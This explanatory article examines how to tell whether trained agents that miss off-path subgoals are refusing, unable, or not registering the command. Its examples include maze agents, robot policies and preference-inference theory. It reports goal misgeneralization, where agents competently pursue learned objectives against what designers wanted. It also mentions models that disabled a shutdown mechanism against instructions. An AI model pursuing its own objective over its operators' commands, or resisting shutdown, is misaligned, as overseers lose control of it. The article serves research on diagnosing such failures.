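# Telling refusal from inability when trained agents fail off-path subgoals

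## What do refusal and inability mean for a trained agent?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes an environment (a maze, a video game, a kitchen seen through a robot's cameras) and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the function that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that is trained rather than written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward when they go well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Many robot policies instead learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

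Neither procedure directly sets the agent's goal. The designers choose the reward, but they have to observe the agent to find out what it tends towards after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the cheese, but its learned objective, meaning the end state its behaviour tends towards after training, was the corner.

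Often a person wants the agent to do something else on the way to its goal. A subgoal is an intermediate state that someone outside the agent tells it to reach first, and it can take several forms. In *Learning User-Defined Sub-Goals Using Memory Editing in Reinforcement Learning*, Lee (2022) marked a square for a grid agent by adding the square's coordinates to the agent's observation. Other systems take a goal vector, a list of numbers that represents a place or a direction. Robots usually take language. In *Atomic Policy* (2026), a supervising program sends the robot short phrases such as "grasp the blue cube and lift it". In each case the policy has two inputs, and researchers write it as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and subgoal g.

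Some subgoals require almost no change in the agent's behaviour, because it would have passed through them anyway. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this with a simulated point moving towards a final goal. The experimenters replaced that goal with a nearer target and compared the agent's actions before and after. When the target was halfway along a shortest route, the two actions had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. When the target was equally far away but off the route, the average cosine was −0.07, so the directions were essentially unrelated. An off-path subgoal, like the second target, lies away from the route the agent would take to its learned objective, so reaching it requires different behaviour.

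### The exit and the flag

In an invented example, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. Training rewarded it for reaching an exit at the east end of a long main corridor, with more reward for getting there sooner. In some training runs, it also received a command to touch a flag first. The command gave the flag's row and column, and the flag was always in the main corridor or right beside it. An experimenter now puts the flag at the back of a side corridor that the agent has hardly ever entered and sends the command. The agent walks straight to the exit without touching the flag.

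This is a conflict probe, a test in which the agent must give up progress towards its learned objective to reach the subgoal. The agent also walks straight to the exit in the same scene when it has no subgoal, so its failure looks the same as its default behaviour. The failure has three quite different explanations.

One possibility is refusal, or override. The agent registers the command and could reach the flag, but the exit determines what it does. Philosophers have long disagreed about what an ability is. For now, "could" means that this same agent, without further training, would get to the flag from where it stands if nothing pulled it elsewhere.

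The agent may instead be unable to reach the flag, meaning that it would miss it even with nothing pulling it elsewhere. The side corridor has corners and dead ends unlike anything in training (it is "out of distribution"), so the network's choices there may be little better than random.

The remaining explanation is that the subgoal is unregistered, meaning that the command never affects the agent's choice of action or that the agent treats it as a different command. In the first case, π(a | o, g) is the same for every g. The second case is easier to overlook. Every flag in training stood in or beside the main corridor, so the row number hardly varied, and the network may have learned to use only the column. The command then amounts to "cross the main corridor at this column", which the agent does on its way to the exit.

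The explanations come apart if the experimenter takes the exit away.

| Explanation of the missed flag | With the exit removed | If the flag and the command then change place |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent goes to the flag | It goes to the new place |
| Inability | It still misses the flag | It may change course, but succeeds only where the ground is familiar |
| Unregistered subgoal | It acts as it would with no command, or heads for the wrong square | Its path stays the same, or follows only the part of the command it uses |

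The middle column requires removing the learned objective, which may not be the exit. If training has produced an agent that heads for the east end of the corridor whether or not the exit is there, deleting the exit square leaves its objective in place. The agent still goes east and misses the flag, so it looks unable to reach the flag when it is able. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent that behaved the same way, going to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

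A missed flag can also have more than one cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) allows that a policy may learn several goals, which interact in complicated ways in new situations, and competence comes in degrees. The agent might turn into the side corridor, hesitate at an unfamiliar corner, and head back towards the exit. If it had been less drawn to the exit, or had known the corner better, it might have reached the flag. Robot policies show signs of such mixed causes. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the object that training had tied to a scene, and the policies followed other instructions more often but still failed most of the time.

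Lee's grid agent is about the closest real counterpart to the invented agent. Its original task was to reach a target square. To teach it subgoals, Lee took stretches of its past runs, mostly its best ones, and relabelled them as though a square it later reached had been the subgoal. After 50,000 training episodes, the agent could usually pass through squares Lee picked and then go on to the target. It sometimes skipped one, typically when reaching it required zigzagging or going a long way back.

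Lee's remarks on these misses support three different readings. He notes that the agent's task was to reach the target, so it had no need to double back, which suggests refusal. He also notes that it could reach almost only squares it had visited before, which suggests inability. The subgoal's coordinates shifted the agent's first move in the expected direction, but usually only in areas it had already visited, so elsewhere the command may not have registered. No experiment in the paper separates these readings, and the training method makes them hard to separate after the fact. Squares taken from the agent's best runs lie on good routes to the target, so a square off those routes was both a detour and unfamiliar to the agent.

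### What the word "refusal" leaves out

Refusal here describes what the agent registers, what it could do and what decides its actions. It implies no awareness, intent or defiance, and the description can be true of a network with a few thousand parameters. It is also unrelated to a chatbot's refusal, which is a written statement that it will not help with a request. Developers often deliberately train chatbots to write such statements. The grid agent produces no text, and its designers wanted it to touch the flag.

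*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gave an early, similar definition for language models. It counts a model as "intent misaligned" when it gives one output where the user would prefer another, provided that it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. Despite the name, both conditions concern what the model is able to do. If the first isn't met, the failure is inability. The second is close to registering the subgoal but weaker, since a model may be able to notice a request and still not notice it.

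The conclusion drawn from the experiment behind the definition depends on those conditions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote buggier programs when the prompt contained subtly buggy examples, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. Codex did better with clean examples, so the researchers concluded that it was capable of writing better code. They acknowledged that the odd prompts might have confused the model, leaving it unable to write good code *after seeing them*. They thought this unlikely because the public code in its training data is full of ordinary bugs. That is a reasonable inference from the training data, but not a test of whether the model could still write good code after such prompts. For the second condition, they assumed that a little extra training would teach the model to detect the instruction.

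### Robots that take intermediate commands

The question matters in practice because current robot policies run on intermediate commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The policy accepts a running series of subtask instructions ("open the fridge door"), along with generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A person can talk it through a job it has never done, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer.

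Ai and colleagues also gave the robot commands that reversed what it had seen in training. The data always showed dishes going into a dish bin and rubbish into the trash, and one test asked for the opposite. Another asked the robot to carry food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data showed only the trip from fridge to microwave. The new policy did much better than its predecessors on both, but on the microwave task the generated images were critical to success. Since the network and the arms stayed the same, the robot may have had the skill all along and not understood the verbal command. But an image also shows the robot how to proceed, so it may have supplied some of the missing competence as well as a clearer command.

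There is better evidence that agents can fail to understand commands. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that a robot may fail to pick up an unfamiliar object by name but succeed when told to pick up whatever is at given pixel coordinates. The robot in such a case can pick up the object but doesn't recognize it from its name. In the paper's trials, pointing at a spot or tracing a path for the gripper worked best on tasks with unfamiliar objects.

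An agent can also continue its default behaviour when the instruction gives it little to act on. In a test reported in *InstructMove* (2026), a robot policy reached for some object in 99% of cases when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. When the instruction named a different object that was in the scene, the policy could often find it. The instruction therefore influenced which object the policy reached for but didn't determine whether it reached for one.

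*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) further complicates the idea of "registering" a subgoal. Jiang, Cao and colleagues kept a scene fixed but asked for a different object from the one paired with it in training. In simulation, four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet a simple classifier reading the networks' internal activity could accurately recover which object the instruction had named, and changing the instruction shifted the networks' intermediate action predictions. The networks had plainly encoded the instruction, but it is less clear whether they had encoded it correctly, because the part of the network handling the new object's name sometimes kept its attention on the old object. The new objects were visible, within reach and present elsewhere in the training data, which makes inability a weaker explanation but does not rule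 it out.

*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that looks most like refusal. A robot on its way to close an oven is told to put a bowl in the sink, but goes on to close the oven. It can do both tasks when it starts them fresh. In simulation, three leading policies each succeeded on over 90% of single tasks, but when the experimenters switched the instruction midway, the average success rate on the new task was between 25% and 40%.

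A policy that can do two tasks may still be unable to switch to the second partway through the first. Chen and colleagues' method instead relies on the natural inference that the policy ignored the new instruction. They assume competence at each task and attribute failures after a switch to poor steerability, their word for how well a policy responds to new instructions in whatever state it is in. But they assume competence only from states in that task's own demonstrations. A robot with its arm halfway to the oven door may not be in such a state, and a policy that can move the bowl from a standing start may be unable to do so from there. Their diagnosis, that training runs for different tasks share too few states, fits inability about as well as it fits refusal. They also describe some states as "instruction-blind", meaning that the policy acts much the same whatever the instruction, which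 describes an unregistered subgoal well.

### What each mistake costs

If the grid agent misses the flag because it is lost, an evaluator who calls this refusal wrongly blames a misaligned objective. Developers may then spend months trying to remove a pull towards the exit that played no part in the failure, or keep a harmless system off the market. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar false alarm in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism, against instructions, while solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but closer study traced it to confusion. *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also starts from the difficulty that a worrying action is not enough to establish misalignment, since confusion can produce it too.

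The opposite mistake, treating refusal as inability, hides an objective the agent has, and is probably worse, at least for capable systems. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation) can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. An evaluator who blames the missed flag on a lack of skill will also tend to recommend making the agent more skilled. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains why that can backfire, using an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world changes and another of what counts as good. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

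So the remedies differ. For inability, the grid agent needs wider training, with more mazes, more side corridors and runs that start in awkward places. For refusal, it needs a changed objective, such as runs in which reaching the exit without the flag gives no reward. An unregistered subgoal may need only a different way of sending the command. People call the remedies for both inability and refusal "more varied training", but it matters what varies. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on a platform game with endlessly varied levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get past the obstacles, but it headed for the right-hand end instead of the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced this problem.

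A developer can sometimes address all the possible causes at once. Chen and colleagues added training data in which a robot is given a new instruction partway through a task and carries it out. On a real robot, this more than doubled the success rate after a switch. The new data taught the policy both how to move from unfamiliar positions and to act on the instruction there, so we cannot tell from the improvement which of the two had been missing.

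## Why do off-path subgoals confuse the two?

As a subgoal moves further from the agent's usual route, refusal and inability both become more likely. In the grid example, suppose the experimenter moves the flag from the mouth of the side corridor to a square ten steps in. The agent now needs twenty extra steps, ten in and ten out, to touch the flag and still get to the exit, so it loses more of the reward that training taught it to collect. It must also make ten correct moves in a row through squares it has hardly ever seen. If it now misses the flag more often, refusal and inability are confounded because both became more likely at the same time, and the results can't show which one caused the misses.

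Ordinary training creates the confound. As a reinforcement learning agent gets better at its task, it spends more of its time on the highest-reward routes, so it gets the least practice in places that are out of its way. Demonstrations for robots have a similar gap, because people recording a task rarely wander off partway through. The command can also become unfamiliar. For example, a flag at the back of the side corridor has a row number that the agent never received in training.

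The same gap helps explain how an agent can end up with a conflicting objective. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed mazes in which the cheese is usually in one corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect at reaching the corner can do badly at reaching the cheese. Suppose that each maze gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing mazes make up 1% of training. A policy that is perfect at reaching the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may settle on that policy. A conflicting objective therefore survives most easily where training contained few conflicts, and a conflict probe puts the agent in such a rare situation. Rare conflicts often occur in unfamiliar surroundings, though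 not always, since one maze corridor looks much like another.

### How small errors add up

An agent that is nearly always right at each step can still fail on a long path. Suppose it picks the correct step 99% of the time, independently at each step, and a single wrong step ends the attempt. Its chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If unfamiliar surroundings lower its reliability to 90% per step, that chance falls to about 12%, though someone watching a single move would barely notice the difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the path length at which the chance of success falls to s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps for per-step reliability p. The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% reliability and about 7 steps at 90%.

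This calculation assumes constant reliability, which is too optimistic for an agent that can get lost. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied policies that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the chance that such a policy picks the wrong action in a state the expert visits, and let the task last T steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the policy would make about Tε mistakes. But a mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited. The training data doesn't cover that state, so the policy may keep making mistakes until the end. It has roughly an ε chance of going astray at each of T steps, and each time it can get up to T steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε.

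An agent with a 1% error rate per step averages 0.2 wrong steps on a 20-step path if it recovers at once from every mistake, and about 2 if it stays lost after the first. On a 40-step path, the averages are 0.4 and about 7. Doubling the path length therefore doubles the number of wrong steps for the agent that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for the one that doesn't. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this faster growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

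*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the worst case occurs and the cost grows with the square of the task's length. The cost grows only in proportion to length if the policy is just as accurate in the states its own mistakes lead to, and if a competent agent could recover from any mistake within a few steps. An agent can usually recover this way from a wrong turn in a maze, but not from dropping a glass.

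Later work has found that error can grow more slowly or much faster than this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the square in the bound comes from adding up a penalty at every step. When a task is scored as a single success or failure, as touching a flag is, the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length. Under favourable assumptions about the network and its training loss, it need not grow at all. Robots can fare much worse because their actions are continuous quantities, such as joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, though policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this.

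All these results are based on how well the policy copies the expert on the expert's own route. An off-path subgoal deliberately takes the agent off that route before it has made any mistake, so a low ε gives little assurance about how the agent will behave there.

Failure can also become more common as a task gets longer when the agent has no competing objective. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed and nothing to gain from a wrong total. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further than it did after an equally long history of correct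 answers. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering.

Real agents also make early mistakes that persist. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and none of the agents' responses removed it. The sample contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents recover.

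### Two agents with nearly the same results

Refusal can produce almost the same figures as compounding error. Imagine two versions of the grid agent. The unreliable one always turns into the side corridor when told to, but each step it takes there has only a 90% chance of being right, and one wrong step loses the flag. The reluctant one never takes a wrong step, but it turns in less often as the detour gets longer. For a flag d squares into the corridor, its chance of turning in is 1/(1 + e^−(0.9 − 0.15d)), a standard formula for a choice between two options.

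| Squares into the side corridor | Extra steps before the exit | Unreliable agent touches the flag | Reluctant agent touches the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 54% |
| 10 | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 40 | 12% | 11% |

With 50 trials at each distance, chance alone would often produce bigger differences than these. An experimenter who records only whether the agent touched the flag could not tell the two apart, and testing more distances along the same corridor would not help much.

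### The maze agent and the cheese

The best-documented real example is one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese in its mazes was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, sees an image of the whole maze and picks a direction at each step. In new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

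Mini and colleagues studied the agent's behavior at the "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes that had such a square and had the cheese outside its training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the top-right corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent pursues several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues.

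That seems right, but we can't tell from the three distances why the agent misses the cheese when it does. Cheese that is many steps away requires a bigger detour, and also gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Cheese far from the corner is further from the agent's usual destination, and also in a place where training never put it. Straight-line distance is more interesting because, for a fixed number of steps, increasing it doesn't lengthen the route. Mini and colleagues infer that cheese attracts the agent more strongly when it is visually close, which seems to have more to do with how well the network registers the cheese.

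The distances are also hard to separate from one another. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping either from the model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one, and the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk was longer. This separates walking distance from straight-line distance, but a longer walk is still both less worthwhile and harder to complete.

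Some individual runs look more like refusal. In one maze described in the team's earlier online write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the agent gets to within three squares of the cheese and then goes to the top-right corner. Compounding error is a poor explanation for that, unless walls made the path to the cheese much longer. In other mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and the write-up corrects the team's first impression that these were simply its goals. The objective that a subgoal is supposed to conflict with is therefore also partly a guess.

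### Steering the agent from inside

Mini and colleagues then found a way to give the agent something very like a subgoal. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that these channels affected the agent's moves, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

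They next set one number in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. Without any further training, the agent often walked there, sometimes ignoring the real cheese. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Either way, someone outside the agent picks the square, and the edit acts as a command to go there.

To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues recorded the policy's probability of making each correct move along the shortest path to the target. They then took the geometric mean of these t probabilities, which is the t-th root of their product.

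P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here aᵢ is the correct move in state sᵢ. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with eleven.

The root makes short and long paths comparable, since an agent that gives every correct move a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 at any distance. A falling score therefore reflects something other than path length, such as less reliable moves or a stronger tendency to head elsewhere. But the root also hides compounding error. The chance of walking straight to the target is P to the power t, so a score of 0.695 means a 16% chance over 5 steps and less than 0.1% over 20. The agent may still get there less directly, by stepping back and forth.

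The score also doesn't show where on the path the agent goes wrong. Suppose an agent gives the correct move a probability of 99% on 19 steps and 1% on the remaining one, where it turns off towards the corner. Its score is 0.79. An agent that gives every correct move a probability of 79% gets the same score. The first agent looks like a case of refusal, while the second looks more like inability.

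Steering worked less well away from the agent's usual route. Mini and colleagues took the first 100 mazes, removed the cheese, and aimed an edit at every open square. The further a square was, in walking distance, from the path between the bottom-left start and the top-right corner, the lower its average score. When they instead copied in channel values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still mostly went to the top right.

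All three explanations fit this result. The agent's tendency to go to the corner may have outweighed the effect of the edit, or the agent may have been less reliable in side passages that it rarely entered late in training. The edit may also have been a poor way to direct the agent. During training, these channels only had to signal cheese in the top-right region, so the later layers were never trained to respond to a signal from the bottom of the maze.

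### What the control rules out

Mini and colleagues noticed that the unedited agent was also less likely to walk to squares far from its usual route. To control for this, they divided each square's score with the edit by its score without it. A ratio above 1 means the edit helped. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance.

This is good evidence that the edit affects the agent even when the target is distant. An edit that only scrambled the agent's choices might also raise the scores of distant squares, but it should lower the scores of squares close to the usual route, and the ratio was above 1 for those squares too.

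But the ratio can't separate refusal from inability. Suppose that a distant square scores 0.40 without the edit and 0.50 with it, a ratio of 1.25. The agent is refusing if the pull of the corner keeps the score down to 0.50, and unable if it is unreliable in that part of the maze. The edit raises the score in both cases. We need to explain why the unedited score was low, and dividing by that score removes this information from the result. The ratio can also make the effect look more useful than it is. Over 20 steps, an increase from 0.40 to 0.50 makes the agent almost 90 times as likely to walk straight to the square, but the chance is still about one in a million.

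Removing the cheese didn't remove the conflict either. Mini and colleagues did it to reduce variance, and it did take away one competing target, but the agent still tended to head towards the top-right corner, much as the grid agent might still go east after the experimenter deletes the exit. Every distant target was therefore both a detour from the corner and a longer walk through less familiar passages. Separating refusal from inability would have required distant targets that didn't conflict with the agent's learned objective.

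The researchers tried an edit that might have weakened the pull of the corner. They compared the network's activity in a maze with its activity in a version where the agent could get further into the top right, and called the difference the "top-right vector". Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it surprisingly didn't make the agent less likely to go there, so they couldn't use it to remove the pull.

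Another comparison in the paper separates the explanations better. Putting real cheese on the target square steered the agent better than any of the edits. The passages and the pull of the corner were the same, but the agent could reach more of the target squares with a better signal, so inability can't explain all the failures that followed an edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find, which would make their edits incomplete commands. The failures that remain with real cheese in place could still be refusal or inability.

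### Later work on how agents choose targets

A 2025 follow-up, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, looked for similar controls in Craftax, a larger game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. Its internal activity predicted its next actions no better than the visible state of the game did, and edits based on those predictions failed to redirect it. This failure suggests very little about refusal, because the edits may never have amounted to a command the network could register.

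Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. The original could already do many of these tasks, so the new weights probably mainly changed what the agent pursued. But the copies had practiced their new tasks for 50 million steps, so the transferred weights may also have added some skill. The method also seemed to work only for goals connected to the agent's training, and the write-up doesn't describe a way to point the agent at an arbitrary target.

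Brown and Young (2026) studied choice more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair. For each run, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps.

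The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence agents after the second. A merely lost agent would be unlikely to produce such an orderly ranking, so these results support the idea that trained agents can have stable preferences in unfamiliar situations. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent may pass over an object it doesn't recognize.

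Recording "neither" separately is useful because it distinguishes runs in which the agent chose the other object from runs in which it reached neither. But Brown and Young's model for predicting preferences from training treats "neither" as a third option with a fixed value of zero. An agent that spends 200 steps lost on its way to an object then looks the same as one that the object doesn't attract.

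## Can behaviour alone settle the question?

Collecting more behaviour, from more mazes and more runs, cannot resolve these confounds by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of what an agent would do in every possible situation fits many different accounts of what the agent pursues and how well it pursues it.

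Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer what they want and how they go wrong at the same time. An evaluator watching the grid agent walk past the flag has to infer the same two things about the agent.

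### A planner and a reward

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state, and a policy π picks one action in every state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything about how the agent turns what it values into action, including its blind spots, so it need not do any planning in the ordinary sense. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, so watching the agent for longer would add no information.

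Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward, but more sensible planners are also consistent with the agent missing the flag. Suppose the state includes the command and whether the agent has touched the flag, and each step reduces the total reward by 0.001. One reward function, R_exit, gives 1 for reaching the exit. Another, R_flag, gives 1 for touching the flag and 0.1 for reaching the exit. The flag is ten squares into the side corridor, so the detour reduces the total reward by only 0.02.

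| Reading | Planner | Reward | What the agent does | What the same planner would do with R_flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Finds the best route anywhere in the maze | R_exit | Walks straight to the exit | Touches the flag, then exits |
| Inability | Finds the best route, but only within the main corridor | R_flag | Walks straight to the exit | Walks straight to the exit |
| Indifference | Returns "walk straight to the exit" for any reward | Any | Walks straight to the exit | Walks straight to the exit |

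The agent behaves the same way under the refusal and inability readings, which differ in what its planner would do with a different reward. The policy is the planner's output for a single reward, so it doesn't show what the planner would do with another. A planner confined to the main corridor also produces this walk when its reward is R_exit. That agent would miss the flag both because R_exit doesn't reward reaching it and because the planner can't leave the corridor.

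Armstrong and Mindermann also describe much odder pairs. Let R_π be 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for any other. A greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then reproduces π exactly. On this reading, the agent values each of its steps for its own sake and never makes a mistake. A planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward also reproduces π if the reward is changed to -R_π. On this second reading, the agent dislikes every step it takes.

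For any planner p and reward R that produce the policy π, negating both produces the same policy. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The behaviour that fits the refusal reading therefore also fits a reading in which the agent wants to stay away from the exit and fails as badly as possible.

### Does simplicity help?

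When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any compatible pair gives π when p is applied to R, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. One of the odd pairs wraps π in a planner that ignores its input, and another wraps it in a reward that checks whether an action matches π. These pairs need little more than π itself, so they are close to the simplest possible, at least in any reasonable programming language. A pair's mirror image adds only two minus signs to its program. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

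Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reading people would find reasonable is *more* complex than the odd ones, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Critics have replied that this doesn't follow, because the shortest program for the policy might itself be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward. If the shortest description of a maze agent is "search for the quickest route to the exit", an odd pair of planner and reward has to contain that search plus a wrapper, so the sensible pair is simpler by a few symbols. The critics add that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, where one could also devise peculiar laws that reproduce the whole history of the universe.

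This is a good objection to the conjecture, which rests on informal arguments. But it does less to rule out the mirror images, which are about as simple as the originals however the shortest program works. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a similar case from physics, a theory strictly equivalent to general relativity, and points out that it doesn't matter which of the two we use because they make the same predictions. Two accounts of an agent's preferences can also be "prediction-identical", but an evaluator still has to choose between them, because refusal and inability need different remedies.

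Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, wrote that the result is neither irrelevant nor a case for radical scepticism, though readers tend to take it as one or the other. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

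It is unclear how many such assumptions an algorithm would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, it can learn the categories from a few labelled examples of biases and preferences, then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise because some biases resemble preferences more closely than they resemble other biases. His example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. He considers this bias formally very close to a taste. A more intelligent algorithm would do no better if the categories are poorly separated.

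### What breaks the tie

For the grid agent, a useful assumption is that its skill at a route does not depend on where the exit is. Suppose that the experimenter moves the exit to the back of the side corridor, just beyond the flag, and the agent now follows the command and touches the flag on its way. If the assumption holds, the agent could also have reached the flag in the original maze, and the inability reading is wrong. (The next section describes how to build such tests.)

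Without the assumption, a critic can propose a planner that is able to navigate the side corridor only when the exit is there. Moving the exit reveals another part of the policy, but the theorem already covers the whole policy, so the observation alone can't rule out this planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work from 2019 that also relies on added assumptions. It either learns the planner from labelled cases or starts from a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

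When behaviour fits both explanations, a false assumption about the agent's mistakes can lead an observer to choose the wrong one. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", under which an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better options are then more likely, and mistakes are random. But a network that misreads a certain corner may take the same wrong turn there on every run. An observer who assumes random mistakes will conclude that the agent preferred that turn.

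Experimenters can test several of the assumptions about a trained agent that they would have to take on trust for a human. They can do this because they know what reward the agent received and what data it trained on, can restart it from exactly the same state a thousand times, and can read and alter its network.

To test whether skill depends on the exit, the experimenters can keep the flag where it is, put the exit in several places that don't conflict with it, and count how often the agent takes a correct step in the side corridor. If the figure is about 95% every time, the assumption looks reasonable, but if it ranges from 95% to 60%, the assumption is false. They can't run this check on the original maze, because a wrong step there could come from either a lack of skill or the pull of the exit, so they have to extrapolate from the other placements.

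Another assumption is that the command works equally well in both mazes. Experimenters can check this by changing only the command and seeing whether the agent's action probabilities change. A lack of change is harder to interpret in the original maze, because a strong enough tendency to head for the exit could hide the effect of a command that the network has processed.

It is also harder to test whether the pull disappears when the exit is moved or removed, because the agent may have learned an objective other than the exit. The experimenters can place the grid agent in mazes with no exit and no command and see whether it drifts east. If it does, the exit square probably didn't attract it.

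No behavioural test can exclude the mirror images, which are agents with reversed values and a reversed planner that cancels them out. We can dismiss them because we know how the agent was made. Training reinforces actions that earn reward, and nothing in that process favours this combination.

Looking inside the agent can also distinguish between explanations that no behaviour can distinguish. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, in which case her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case her program estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Both programs call in this hand,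 but anyone who can read the code can tell whether Alice wants the money or wants to flatter Bob.

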